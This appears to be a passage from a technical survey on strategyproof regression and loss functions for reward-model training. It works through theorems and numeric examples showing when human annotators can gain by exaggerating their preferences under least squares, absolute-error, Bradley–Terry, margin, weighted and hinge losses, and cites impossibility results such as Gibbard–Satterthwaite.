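Juan Perote-Peña and Javier Perote had earlier claimed, in *Strategy-proof estimators for simple regression* (2004), that a wider family of lines is truthful. Their rules take medians of the angles from the points in one set to the points in another, and the two sets may interleave along the feature axis. Chen and colleagues found counterexamples. In one, honest reports produce a flat line at 1, and a person whose true value is 3 can raise their fitted value from 1 to 1.8 by reporting 1.8. The rules are truthful if the two sets are identical, if a vertical line separates them, or if they are disjoint and one contains a single person. In all three cases the rules are equivalent to resistant lines, possibly with another rank in place of the median.

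With d coefficients, the rule needs d groups of people and returns the hyperplane that makes the chosen residual in every group zero. The groups must be well separated in feature space, meaning that however they are split into two sets, a flat boundary can separate those sets. Chen and colleagues used results related to the ham sandwich theorem (which says that one flat cut can halve several sets at once) to show that exactly one hyperplane makes all the chosen residuals zero. They do not know whether, with two or more features, there are always suitable groups that each contain a fixed share of the people. This matters for a reward model with thousands of coefficients, because very small groups would give a few annotators most of the influence.

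### The price in squared error

These truthful rules fit the data less closely than least squares does. Chen and colleagues compared the squared error of truthful rules with the least-squares minimum and showed that no truthful rule can always keep the ratio below 2. They also showed that with n people, the ratio never exceeds n for the rule that minimizes ordinary absolute error. For 100,000 annotators, the best guaranteed ratio could therefore have been anywhere from 2 to 100,000.

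Huang and colleagues closed the gap in September 2026. They still minimise absolute error, but they weight each person by the square root of their leverage. The squared error is then at most d + 1 times the minimum, however many people there are. (ChatGPT found the proof after the researchers had proposed the weights.)

The proof treats the n residuals as one vector. All the vectors of fitted values that the model can produce lie in a d-dimensional space L. Changing the coefficients therefore changes only the part of the residual vector that lies in L. The part perpendicular to L is the same for every fit, and it equals r*, the vector of least-squares residuals. If r̂ is the residual vector of the truthful rule and P projects a vector onto L, then

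‖r̂‖² = ‖r*‖² + ‖P r̂‖².

It remains to bound the last term. If τᵢ is person i's leverage, a residual of one unit at their point contributes a vector of length √τᵢ to the projection. Let W(r) = Σ √τᵢ |rᵢ|, which is what the rule minimises. Then

‖P r̂‖ ≤ W(r̂) ≤ W(r*) ≤ √(Σ τᵢ) · ‖r*‖ = √d · ‖r*‖.

The first step holds because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The second holds because r̂ minimises W, and the third is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Squaring both sides shows that the extra error is at most d times the minimum.

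For the five annotators, the weights are about 0.77, 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.77. The larger weights at the ends are just enough to make the line pass through the first and fifth points instead of the first four. The line's squared error is 21.9, compared with a minimum of 10 and a guaranteed maximum of 30. The four quantities in the chain of inequalities are 3.45, 3.86, 3.87 and 4.47, so most of the slack here is in the first and last steps.

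### Why no truthful rule guarantees less

Huang and colleagues also proved that d + 1 is the best possible guarantee for a deterministic rule. The same is true of rules that use a lottery, provided each person wants to minimise their expected squared error.

The proof uses d + 1 people whose features force the fitted values to sum to zero. If the true values sum to t, the residuals do too. Least squares makes the residuals equal, so the total squared error is t² / (d + 1).

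Now consider one of these people. If their true value were lower by t, the model could fit the data perfectly, and a rule with any finite guarantee would have to do so. Raise the value gradually from there. Truthfulness determines how fast this person's expected squared error grows, namely at twice their expected residual, since at any other rate they would gain by reporting a slightly different value. When all the values sum to s, the residuals do too, so together the d + 1 errors grow at a rate of 2s. By the time the sum reaches t they total t², which is d + 1 times the minimum. (Raising different people's values leads through different data sets, so the full proof averages over a large region of data sets in which the differences wash out.)

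This argument also explains why randomising does not improve accuracy. Lotteries usually help by averaging several fits, which reduces squared error. But when people also judge their own results by squared error, the incentive conditions fix the total error, so any rule that averages must also include enough extreme outcomes to cancel the benefit.

### A better lottery when people mind absolute error

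Huang and colleagues can guarantee much more if people want to minimise their expected absolute error. Their rule draws a set of b people, favouring sets whose features point in different directions. Among the regressions that fit those people's reports exactly, it picks the one with the least squared error over everyone. The expected squared error is at most (d + 1) / (d − b + 1) times the minimum, so smaller sets guarantee better accuracy.

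Truthfulness limits how small the set can be. A person with leverage τ is in the set with probability (b/d)τ, and in that case a lie of size δ costs them δ. Otherwise they still have some influence on the rest of the fit, which averages ((d − b)/d)τ over the draws, and this limits what the lie can gain them. The expected cost is at least as large as the expected gain if b is at least d/2. With b = d/2 (or, when d is odd, an even chance of the whole numbers on either side), the guarantee is

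2 − 1 / (⌈d/2⌉ + 1),

where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. Huang and colleagues proved that no truthful lottery guarantees less for people of this kind. When the task is to choose one number, this rule is Feldman and Wilf's coin toss.

For the five annotators, d is 2, so the rule draws one of them, with probabilities 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.3. The table compares this rule with the others.

| Rule | Squared error, honest scores | Fifth annotator's distance from 10 if honest | Same annotator, claiming 13.3 |
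|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 10 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Absolute error, equal weights | 25 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Absolute error, leverage weights | 21.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Draw one person, then least squares | 15 (expected) | 2.0 (expected) | 2.0 (expected) |

As with the coin toss, the fifth annotator does no worse by exaggerating under the lottery than by being honest.

### What a worst-case ratio predicts

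With d = 1, the guarantees are 2 for a deterministic rule and 1.5 for the lottery. For a reward model with 4,096 coefficients, they are 4,097 and 1.9995. These guarantees do not imply that a developer who needs truthful scores must use the lottery or accept a useless reward model.

A ratio of 4,097 means that for some arrangement of features, every deterministic truthful rule does about that badly on some set of scores. A developer's own data may not look like this. The proof above uses only one more person than there are coefficients, so least squares can fit almost everything, and the minimum in the denominator is small. More data would not always help, because Huang and colleagues also construct a bad case with an intercept and about d² people, nearly all of whom judge the same point.

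Results are quite different on ordinary noisy data. Suppose the honest scores of n = 100,000 annotators scatter around a linear function of d = 4,096 features, with independent, normally distributed errors of equal size. Standard large-sample theory implies that minimising absolute error with equal weights increases the squared error by a fraction of about 0.57 · d / (n − d), or roughly 2%. The lottery has a better guarantee, but it nearly doubles the squared error on practically every data set, because its bound holds with equality unless the features are specially arranged. It would also fit the scores of 2,048 randomly drawn annotators exactly, including their careless mistakes.

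The ratio also measures only the fit to the scores that people supplied, whereas a reward model has to score new responses. With the same normal errors, minimizing absolute error gives coefficients with about 57% more variance than least squares does. Discarding 36% of the annotators would increase the variance of least squares by about the same amount.

The lottery's guarantee also depends heavily on how people's dislike of an error grows with its size. If that dislike grows as the error to the power 1.5, halfway between the two cases, the best guarantee Huang and colleagues offer for 4,096 coefficients is about 4,001. They do not know whether a better one exists. Deterministic rules avoid this problem because, without a lottery, a person ranks the possible fitted values by their distance from the truth, whatever the power.

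### When annotators care about more than their own point

All the guarantees so far assume that each person cares about one fitted value. Suppose instead that the fifth annotator wants the chatbot's responses to have as much of the feature as possible, and so wants a steep line. With leverage weights, the line always passes through their reported score, so claiming 100 raises the slope from 2.25 to 24.75. The theorem still holds, because the fitted score of their own response is now 90 points from their honest score, but this annotator doesn't care about that. Equal weights would prevent this manipulation, because raising the claim above 5 wouldn't change the line any further. But if the fifth response had a feature value of 10 instead of 4, it would be so far from the others that the line would pass through its reported score even with equal weights. A truthful rule is therefore not necessarily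 robust against sabotage, or against people with aims that the model doesn't include.

Annotators also judge many responses, and Dekel and colleagues show that minimizing absolute error is then no longer truthful, even when the model is a single constant. Suppose one person's honest scores for three responses are 1, 1 and 0, and another's are 0, 0 and 1. Together they give three 1s and three 0s, and the tie-break chooses 0. If the first person instead reports 1, 1 and 1, the result is 1, and their average error against their honest scores falls from 2/3 to 1/3. This person has exaggerated by appearing more consistent than they are, as the annotator with a true rate of 0.6 did by always choosing A.

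Dekel and colleagues propose a remedy called project-and-fit. The designer fits a function to each person's answers separately, replaces the answers with that function's values, and then fits one function to everyone's replaced answers by minimizing total absolute error. The first person's scores become 1, 1 and 1 whether or not they exaggerate, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. The rule is group strategyproof for constant functions and for lines through the origin in one feature. Its total absolute error is at most 3 times the minimum, and no truthful rule without payments can guarantee a smaller multiple.

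The remedy fails once the model has two coefficients. In the paper's example, one person reports scores of 0 and 1 at feature values 0 and 4, and another has true scores of 1 and 0 at feature values 1 and 2. If the second person answers honestly, the fitted line has slope 1/4 and their average error is 0.625. If they claim 1 and 1, the line becomes flat at 1 and their average error falls to 0.5. Fitting each person's answers first does not help, because a straight line fits both the honest pair and the false pair perfectly.

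Dekel and colleagues conjecture that, with two or more coefficients and at least three answers per person, the only truthful rules able to produce every possible linear function are dictatorships, whose error can be arbitrarily many times the minimum. They expect this because people's preferences over the coefficients are not separable, and Border and Jordan's impossibility theorem depends on that condition. The conjecture covers a reward model with thousands of coefficients and hundreds of answers per annotator.

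Payments would avoid the difficulty. If the designer charges each person an amount equal to the error that the result causes everyone else, each person does best by answering honestly, for any loss function and any number of answers. Dekel and colleagues doubt that this is practical on the internet and note that groups can collude against it. Payment is less of an obstacle with annotators than with ordinary users, because annotators usually receive wages. But the charges work only if a unit of error is worth the same known amount of money to everyone.

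### When everyone exaggerates

A developer might keep least squares and accept that people will exaggerate. Hossain and Shah (2020) study this case in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*. Each person again has one point, and reports must lie on a bounded scale. The designer minimises the sum of the errors, each raised to some power above 1, possibly with a convex regulariser. This includes least squares. People adjust their reports until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their own report.

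They proved that an equilibrium always exists and that all equilibria give the same fitted values. In equilibrium, each person either gets exactly the fitted value they want or reports one end of the scale. More surprisingly, there is always a strategyproof rule that would produce the same fitted values from honest reports.

The simplest case is to put the library at the mean of the reported addresses. In the earlier example, five residents live at kilometres 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 of a 12-kilometre road. In equilibrium the first three claim to live at 0 and the other two at 12, so the mean is 4.8. The rule with evenly spaced phantom voters also puts the library at 4.8 when everyone is honest. The squared error there is 66.2, compared with 66 at the mean of the true addresses, so universal exaggeration does almost no harm here. But if only the residents at 7 and 11 exaggerate, the library moves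 to 6.2, farther from the three honest residents.

Hossain and Shah show that when the task is to choose one number, the equilibrium error can be n times the minimum, even if only one person is strategic. In regression, this ratio has no upper limit. Huang and colleagues have a truthful rule that keeps the ratio to at most d + 1, so a designer who uses least squares and lets people exaggerate has in effect chosen a truthful rule with a worse guarantee.

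But the examples behind these theorems involve very small errors. In the regression example, four annotators score responses with feature values of 0, 0.45, 0.55 and 1, and their true scores are 0, 0.455, 0.545 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the proof, the gap between the two middle feature values can shrink towards zero. An honest least-squares line misses each middle score by about 0.005. The second annotator wants a slightly higher fitted value and the third wants a slightly lower one. Because their responses are so similar, their exaggerations largely cancel out, and they escalate until the second reports 1 and the third reports 0. Both then get the fitted value they wanted. The squared error is about 100 times the minimum, yet the line misses the two outer scores by only about 0.05. The recorded scores are distorted far more, since two annotators who nearly agree now appear to disagree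 completely. A developer who used those scores to study what annotators think, or to fit a different model later, would be badly misled.

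## Which loss functions for pairwise comparisons resist exaggeration

Regression starts from numbers, but most reward models start from choices. An annotator who picks A over B can't claim to want A by 1,000 points, which rules out the crudest exaggeration. The theorem against squared error left open whether exaggeration still pays under the Bradley–Terry loss. It does, and the equation that the fitted weights must satisfy shows why. (Results below that carry no author's name are direct calculations, not published theorems.)

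### The labels enter as a sum

For comparison k, let zₖ be the features of response A minus those of response B, and let the label yₖ be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 if they pick B. In the linear model the reward gap is θ · zₖ, and the loss is

−yₖ log σ(θ · zₖ) − (1 − yₖ) log(1 − σ(θ · zₖ)).

Its derivative with respect to θ is (σ(θ · zₖ) − yₖ) zₖ. At the minimum these derivatives add up to zero, so

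Σ σ(θ · zₖ) zₖ = Σ yₖ zₖ.

The labels appear only on the right, in a sum of d numbers. Two sets of answers to the same comparisons give the same reward model whenever these sums agree, even if the individual answers differ. The fit therefore behaves like a mean. With a single pair, zₖ cancels and the fitted probability equals the share of annotators who picked A.

A false answer changes the sum by only zₖ, whereas in least squares an annotator can make a single report as large as they like. Changing one answer moves θ by about H⁻¹zₖ, where H = Σ σ′(θ · zₖ) zₖzₖᵀ. Since H grows with the number of comparisons, the effect of changing one answer is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the data set.

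But the effect doesn't vanish. Suppose an annotator wants the first response in some other pair to score higher than the second, and let t be the feature difference between them. Answering A instead of B on comparison k changes the score gap in that other pair by about tᵀH⁻¹zₖ. A strategic annotator should therefore answer A when this number is positive and B when it is negative, regardless of which response in comparison k they prefer.

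### Losses that use the strength of a preference

Some developers ask annotators how much better one response is. In *Llama 2* (2023), which describes Meta's chat models of that name, the loss for each comparison is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m),

where the margin m depends on the stated strength. Meta's researchers tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four answers from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", and also 3, 2, 1 and 0. The margins made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, and the larger ones helped more. The practice has not become standard. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, most developers discard the strengths, and Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

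In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) instead proposed multiplying the ordinary loss by the preference's strength, which is 1, 2 or 3. They liken this to showing the model the stronger comparisons more often. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, their model scored 92.7 with weights, and 91.5 both with margins and with the plain loss. When they started from a model already fitted to ratings, it scored 93.7 with weights, 93.0 with margins and 92.7 with the plain loss. Ignoring strength removes one way to exaggerate, and these results suggest that it lowers the score by about one point.

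The next table applies these losses and four others to one pair of responses. Here g is the reward gap, s is +1 for an annotator who picks A and −1 for one who picks B, m is the stated strength, and v = s · m. One annotator thinks A is slightly better (v = 1) and two think B is slightly better (v = −1). The last column shows what happens if the first annotator claims A is much better (v = 3).

| Loss | Formula | Fitted gap, honest | Fitted gap, first claims 3 |
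|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−sg)) | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Logistic with margin | log(1 + e^(m − sg)) | −1.20 | −1.03 |
| Logistic with weight | m · log(1 + e^(−sg)) | −0.69 | +0.41 |
| Squared error on strength | (g − v)² | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Absolute error on strength | abs(g − v) | −1 | −1 |
| Absolute error on labels | abs(y − σ(g)) | falls without limit | falls without limit |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − sg) | −1 | −1 |

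The weighted loss and squared error both let the first annotator reverse the result. The margin loss is much harder to exploit. An annotator who picks A pulls the gap upwards with force σ(m − g), which can't exceed 1. When the gap is zero, even a margin of 0 gives a force of 0.5, so inflating the margin at most doubles the annotator's influence there. In the example, no claimed margin could raise the gap above −1. Under the weighted loss, the weight on Wang and colleagues' scale triples the force. The weighted loss made the best use of honestly reported preference strengths, but it is easier to exploit than the margin loss.

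Wang and colleagues filter their data before fitting, which partly protects it from exaggeration. They ask three to five annotators about each pair, keep the three most similar answers and average them. They drop a pair if those three differ by more than two points or if the average rounds to zero. If three of four annotators say −1, the filter discards a claim of +3 from the fourth, but it would also discard an honest +1. With only three annotators, no answer is discarded, and any one of them can remove a pair by disagreeing with the other two. The filter also doesn't stop an annotator from exaggerating a preference that the majority shares. If the others report 1 and 2, changing an honest 1 to 3 raises the rounded average from 1 to 2 and doubles the weight of the pair.

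### Two losses that count a majority

The last two rows of the table ignore stated strength for a simple reason. If a share p of the labels favours A, the average absolute error on labels is

p(1 − σ(g)) + (1 − p)σ(g) = p + (1 − 2p)σ(g).

This average loss is smallest when the fitted gap g is as high as possible if p is above one half, and as low as possible if p is below it. The average hinge loss has slope 1 − 2p for g between −1 and 1 and rises beyond that range in the direction of the majority, so the fitted gap is +1 if p is above one half and −1 if p is below it. On an isolated pair, both losses therefore take a majority vote.

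However, they count labels rather than people. In the earlier worked example, the first of three annotators raised the pooled share for A from 0.40 to 0.53 by always answering A. This moves the gap from −1 to +1 under the hinge loss, but only from −0.41 to +0.13 under the logistic loss. Replacing a mean with a majority makes exaggeration more effective here, because a small change in the pooled share now has a large effect on the gap.

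The developer can avoid this by first reducing each annotator's answers to a single vote. The votes are then A, B and B whether or not the first annotator exaggerates. The protection comes from this step, and any of the label-based losses would then leave B ahead.

### What a single answer can achieve

Under a loss ℓ that decreases with the winner's lead, an annotator who gives one answer, and wants their preferred response to lead by as much as possible on that same pair, has no reason to lie. Let F be the loss on everybody else's answers, plus any regulariser. If the annotator answers A, the developer minimises F + ℓ(g) and gets a gap g_A. If they answer B, the developer minimises F + ℓ(−g) and gets g_B. Each solution is at least as good as the other on its own data. Adding the two inequalities cancels F and leaves

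ℓ(g_A) − ℓ(−g_A) ≤ ℓ(g_B) − ℓ(−g_B).

For the logistic loss, the hinge loss and absolute error on labels, ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g) always falls as g rises, so g_A is at least as large as g_B and someone who prefers A should report A. The argument doesn't require convexity, and it covers neural networks if training finds the global minimum.

In this narrow case, annotators answer truthfully because the question has only two answers, and the choice of loss hardly matters. Asking how strong their preference is gives them a reason to exaggerate. By the same argument, under either the margin or the weight, claiming the greatest strength never lowers the annotator's preferred gap and usually raises it.

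An annotator who wants A to lead by a particular amount may pick B even though they prefer A. For example, someone who thinks A should lead by 0.41 but expects it to lead by 2 may pick B to narrow the gap. Annotators also usually answer many questions and care about prompts they never saw.

### When comparisons share weights

Suppose a reward model has two weights, one for humour and one for detail. Three annotators compare responses that differ only by one unit of humour, and two of them prefer the less funny one. Ten others compare responses that differ by one unit of detail, and six prefer the more detailed one. A final annotator, whose true weights are 1 for humour and 3 for detail, judges two pairs in which A is two units funnier than B and one unit less detailed. Their honest answer is B both times, because A's value relative to B is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1.

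If they falsely pick A both times, the fitted weight on humour changes sign under all three losses that use only labels.

| Loss | Weight on humour, honest | Weight on humour, two false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −1.11 | +0.66 |
| Hinge | −1 | +1 |
| Absolute error on labels | lowest value allowed | highest value allowed |

The chatbot now prefers the funnier of two equally detailed responses, as this annotator wanted. But the annotator loses out on prompts like the two they judged, where the chatbot now gives A. The gain in the first case is as large as the loss in the second, so the annotator benefits from lying if choices between equally detailed responses come up more often than prompts like those two.

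Nobody changed their answer on the pair that differs only in humour, and the vote on it is still two to one against. The majority would have prevailed if that pair had been fitted in isolation, but the comparisons share weights, so the false answers about mixed pairs override it. Taking the majority verdict on each pair before fitting gives exactly the same two hinge solutions, because only one person judged the mixed pairs.

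A linear reward model fitted in this way sorts comparisons into two classes, so earlier work on truthful classification is relevant. *Tight bounds for strategyproof classification* studies people who label the same set of inputs and care about the errors of one shared classifier. In the hard cases behind its lower bound, a truthful rule has to pick one person at random, with fixed probabilities, and use the classifier that best fits that person's labels. Its error can approach three times the minimum in large groups. Those cases allow any set of classifiers, so they don't prove the same bound for linear rewards with given features, but they suggest that no loss function will both resist exaggeration and keep the error close to the minimum.

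### Why the regression theorem does not carry over

Dekel and colleagues' proof that least-absolute-error regression is truthful requires a convex set of predictions, because it involves moving a short way from one fitted function towards another. The proof does not cover the similar method of minimising absolute error on labels, because its predictions are logistic probabilities, which do not form a convex set.

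Suppose a model has one weight θ, and two comparisons have feature differences of 1 and 3. With θ = 0 the predicted probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and with θ = 2 they are 0.881 and 0.998. Averaging the two predictions for each comparison gives 0.690 and 0.749. To predict 0.690 for the first comparison, θ must be about 0.80, but the second probability is then 0.917. No value of θ gives both averages, so the averaging step in the proof produces predictions that the model cannot make.

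A developer could restore convexity by predicting probabilities of the form 1/2 + θ · z and requiring them all to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem then applies, but an annotator whose ideal probability is 0.6 still cannot report it truthfully when the only allowed answers are 0 and 1.

Absolute error on stated strength is the more natural choice. The gaps θ · z form a convex set, so the theorem applies directly, including with the weights and regularisers that Chen and colleagues added. The theorem covers annotators who rate one pair each and care only about the gap on that pair.

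The humour example shows what happens outside those limits. Suppose every annotator reports a strength of 1 in favour of the response they prefer, and the final annotator again judges two pairs. With honest ratings, the fitted weights are 0 for humour and 1 for detail. If the final annotator understates their preference for B, reporting 0.5 each time, the weight on humour rises to 0.25. The chatbot then favours the funnier of two equally detailed responses and still gives B on the mixed pairs, so the annotator loses nothing by appearing less sure than they are.

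### Random errors and deliberate ones

Several proposed losses are "robust" in another sense. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) is a constant K. One of them is the sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(g), which is the same as absolute error on labels. If random mistakes flip each label with probability ε, the expected loss on a comparison becomes

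(1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(g) + εK.

Here g is the reward of the response that the annotator truly prefers minus the reward of the other response. If ε is below one half, the noise shrinks all differences in loss between reward models by the same factor, so the best reward model stays the same. The logistic and hinge losses lack this property. A convex loss can have it only if it is a straight line.

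Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to error rates that depend on which of the two displayed responses is better. They also prove that a reward model that ranks responses correctly is enough to improve on the reference policy. This matters because the sigmoid loss gives little information about the size of the gaps between rewards.

None of this protects against strategic annotators. In the humour example, 2 of the 15 labels (13%) are false. With unlimited data, random errors at that rate would only multiply every difference in the sigmoid loss by 0.73, but the same share of deliberately chosen errors reversed the sign of a weight. The theorem assumes that errors don't depend on the content of the responses, and a strategic annotator uses that content to decide which labels to falsify. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always favours GPT-4 over an older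 model. But this annotator errs every time the older model did better, and the theorem requires error rates below 50%.

### Borda count as a special case

If every response has a weight of its own, the reward function can take any shape. The sum Σ yₖ zₖ then amounts to a tally of how many comparisons each response won. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this to prove that the fitted scores follow Borda count. Their condition for response a, without a regulariser, is

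Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a over c),

with both sums running over the other responses c. The right side is a's total of wins, and the left side rises with a's score. If a had more wins than b but no higher a score, the two conditions could not both hold. The proof needs every pair to come up equally often, because otherwise a response could collect wins by facing weak opponents.

In one of their examples, 60% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c, another 30% rank them b, c, a, and the remaining 10% rank them c, b, a. A majority prefers a to each of the others. But a wins 60% of its comparisons on average and b wins 65%, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts b first. The supporters of a can reverse this order by lying about the other two responses. If slightly more than a sixth of them claim to prefer c to b, b's average drops below 60% and a comes first.

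Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled shares are enough to compute only some voting rules, so any better rule that another loss might use on the same data must be one of these. Among rules that award points by position in each person's ranking, Borda count is the only one that can be computed from the shares. The shares are also enough for Copeland's rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats by a majority.

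Changing the rule would not solve the incentive problem, however. Suppose annotators may hold any ranking, the reward function can take any shape, and the system gives the top-scoring response. Each loss then defines a voting rule, and if three or more responses can win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorships strategyproof. An and Du conclude that developers have to design the incentives and the sampling of comparisons as well as the rule. (There is an exception for a system that keeps some randomness in its choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that standard fitting is truthful in a limiting case where every annotator answers with complete consistency.)

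### Unanimity and majority failures

Linear rewards rule out many rankings, which limits what annotators can claim but can also make the fitted reward contradict unanimous or majority preferences. Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one scores higher. Majority consistency requires the fit to produce the majority's ranking whenever some linear reward function agrees with the majority on every pair. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the logistic loss, the hinge loss and a wide range of other convex losses violate both requirements, even when every annotator gives a complete ranking.

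For example, suppose three responses lie at a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Sixty percent of the annotators have weights (1, 1) and rank the responses a, b, c. The other 40% have weights (−1, 0) and rank them in reverse. Now suppose a response nearly identical to c is added at c′ = (−0.001, 0.0015). Both groups prefer c′ to c, but the Bradley–Terry fit to all the comparisons has weights of about (0.20, 0.11) and scores c′ below c.

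This happens because the equation for the fitted weights multiplies each label by a feature difference. The disputed comparisons involve long differences and largely determine the weights, while the unanimous one adds almost nothing. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) describe disagreement as a limit on the length of the weight vector. Within that limit, the fit prioritizes avoiding the errors that would increase the loss most. They show that a fixed length can have this effect even with a single, perfectly consistent annotator.

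In the case above, the wrongly ordered scores differ by only about 0.00004, so the failure itself is harmless, but it matters more for incentives. If all the annotators agreed to report the same suitable weights, c′ would beat c, and they would all prefer that choice. A loss that violates unanimity therefore cannot be group strategyproof for people who care about such a pair.

Ge and colleagues also consider fitting the majority verdict on each pair instead of the individual labels. This restores majority consistency but not unanimity. They prove that no rule based only on majority verdicts can guarantee unanimity with linear rewards, but they construct another rule that satisfies both majority consistency and unanimity. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward function could put there, and it never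 contradicts a unanimous preference. This rule does not minimise a loss, and nobody has shown it to be truthful.

More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that both failures persist for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, with as few as three annotators. Unanimity also fails for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers.

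For linear rewards, unanimity returns if the feature differences point in all directions equally often and have the same length, and at least two annotators have different directions of preference. The loss must also be convex, smooth and bounded below, and must penalise errors more than correct answers, which the logistic loss does. The proof rotates the weight vector towards a direction that all annotators favour, which brings it closer to each annotator's own direction. If the lengths vary with direction, unanimity can fail again, and majority consistency fails even when all these conditions hold. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions equally may require new comparisons.

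These conditions do not make annotators truthful. The logistic loss can be written as

log(1 + e^(−g)) = log(2 cosh(g/2)) − g/2,

and the first term is the same whichever response wins. With evenly spread directions of equal length, the first terms add up to something that depends only on the length of θ. The second terms add up to a multiple of −θ · (u₁ + … + uₙ), where uᵢ is annotator i's direction, scaled to length one. The fitted weights therefore point exactly along the mean of the annotators' directions. Means reward exaggeration here as elsewhere. If one annotator's direction is 0° and another's is 90°, the fit points to 45°. By reporting −80°, the first moves it to 5°. Against two opponents at 90°, the best lie is −30°, which moves the fit only from 63° to 60°.

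### The losses compared

| Loss | What it aggregates on one pair | Does stated strength matter? | What theorems and calculations show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Share of labels | No, but consistency does | Follows Borda count if rewards can take any shape (Siththaranjan and colleagues); violates unanimity and majority consistency with linear rewards (Ge and colleagues); false answers can pay (calculated above) |
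| Logistic with margin | Labels, with a bounded bonus for strength | Somewhat | Claiming more strength never lowers the preferred gap (calculated above) |
| Logistic with weight | Share of labels, weighted by strength | Yes, in proportion | Same as for the margin, with larger gains in the example (calculated above) |
| Squared error on strength | Mean strength | Yes, in full | Someone can gain by lying unless the model fits all possible reports exactly (Dekel and colleagues) |
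| Absolute error on strength | Median strength | Only which side of the fit it is on | Group strategyproof if each annotator rates one pair and cares only about its gap (Dekel and colleagues; Chen and colleagues); not truthful when they care about other pairs (calculated above) |
| Absolute error on labels | Majority of labels | No | Random label errors leave the best fit unchanged (Nishimori and colleagues); chosen errors can reverse it (calculated above) |
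| Hinge | Majority of labels | No | Violates unanimity and majority consistency with linear rewards (Ge and colleagues); false answers can pay when comparisons share weights (calculated above) |

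## The proved limit on truthful reward learning

None of the losses compared above is truthful in general for annotators who care about the policy as a whole. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a better fitting method could fix this only by risking a large loss of welfare. With k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best possible welfare, and collecting more data does not help. They also show how much harm a lie can do when the method is not strategyproof.

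### A false dislike

The paper first examines a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare. The method fits a separate parameter vector to each annotator and chooses the policy with the highest average reward, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. With unlimited data the caution has no effect, and it maximises the average of the reported rewards.

Suppose there are two annotators and two possible responses, a and b. The first annotator cares only about the first feature, and the second annotator cares only about the second feature.

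| | Reward of a, features (1/2, 1/2) | Reward of b, features (3/4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second annotator, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| First annotator, claimed weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total with the false claim | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both annotators are honest, the system gives a. If the first annotator claims weights of (1, −1), it gives b, which raises that annotator's reward from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the second annotator's from 1/2 to 0. Average welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The first annotator lies by claiming to dislike a feature they don't care about, which works because a has that feature and b does not.

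Overstating the true preference would also work here, since any claim above (2, 0) makes b win. A developer could prevent that by rescaling every vector to length one, but the false dislike would still work. With the weights (0.6, −0.8), which have length one, b wins by 0.45 to 0.40.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of whichever annotator is worst off. In that example the second annotator's true weights are (1/2, 1/2), so a gives both annotators 1/2, while b gives the first 3/4 and the second 3/8. With honest reports, the system chooses a. Under this rule the first annotator can also gain by understating. If they claim (1/2, 0), their reward appears to be only 1/4 from a and 3/8 from b, so the system switches to b.

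### One annotator against ten

A second construction shows that a single annotator can destroy almost all the welfare. It has eleven annotators, and the developer caps every parameter vector at length 10. Ten annotators have weights (1, 0, 0), and the eleventh has weights (0, 1, 0). Response a has features of about (0.9999, 0, 0), and response b has features of about (0, 0.01, 0.99995).

If everyone is honest, a has a total reward of 9.999 and b has 0.01, so the system gives a. The eleventh annotator gets nothing from a and would get 0.01 from b. Exaggerating their true preference doesn't help, because even a claim of (0, 10, 0) raises b's total only to 0.1. But b has a lot of the third feature, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator claims (0, 0, 10), b's total becomes 9.9995, just above a's. The system then gives b, so the eleventh annotator gains 0.01 while true total welfare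 falls from 9.999 to 0.01. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number makes the proportional loss as large as one likes.

The construction depends on the lengths of the vectors. The honest annotators' vectors are far below the cap, and the liar's claimed vector is as long as all ten of theirs combined. Since longer vectors mean more consistent answers, the method gives one almost perfectly consistent person as much weight as ten moderately consistent ones. Rescaling every vector to length one would make this particular lie fail, because a would then have a total of 9.999 against about 1 for b.

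### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that the difficulty isn't specific to these methods. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that only dictatorships are strategyproof when voters may hold any ranking and at least three alternatives can win. In a dictatorship, the winner is always one fixed voter's favourite among the alternatives that can win.

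With two alternatives, majority vote is truthful, because the only possible lie is to vote for the one you like less. A third alternative lets voters also lie about where they rank it.

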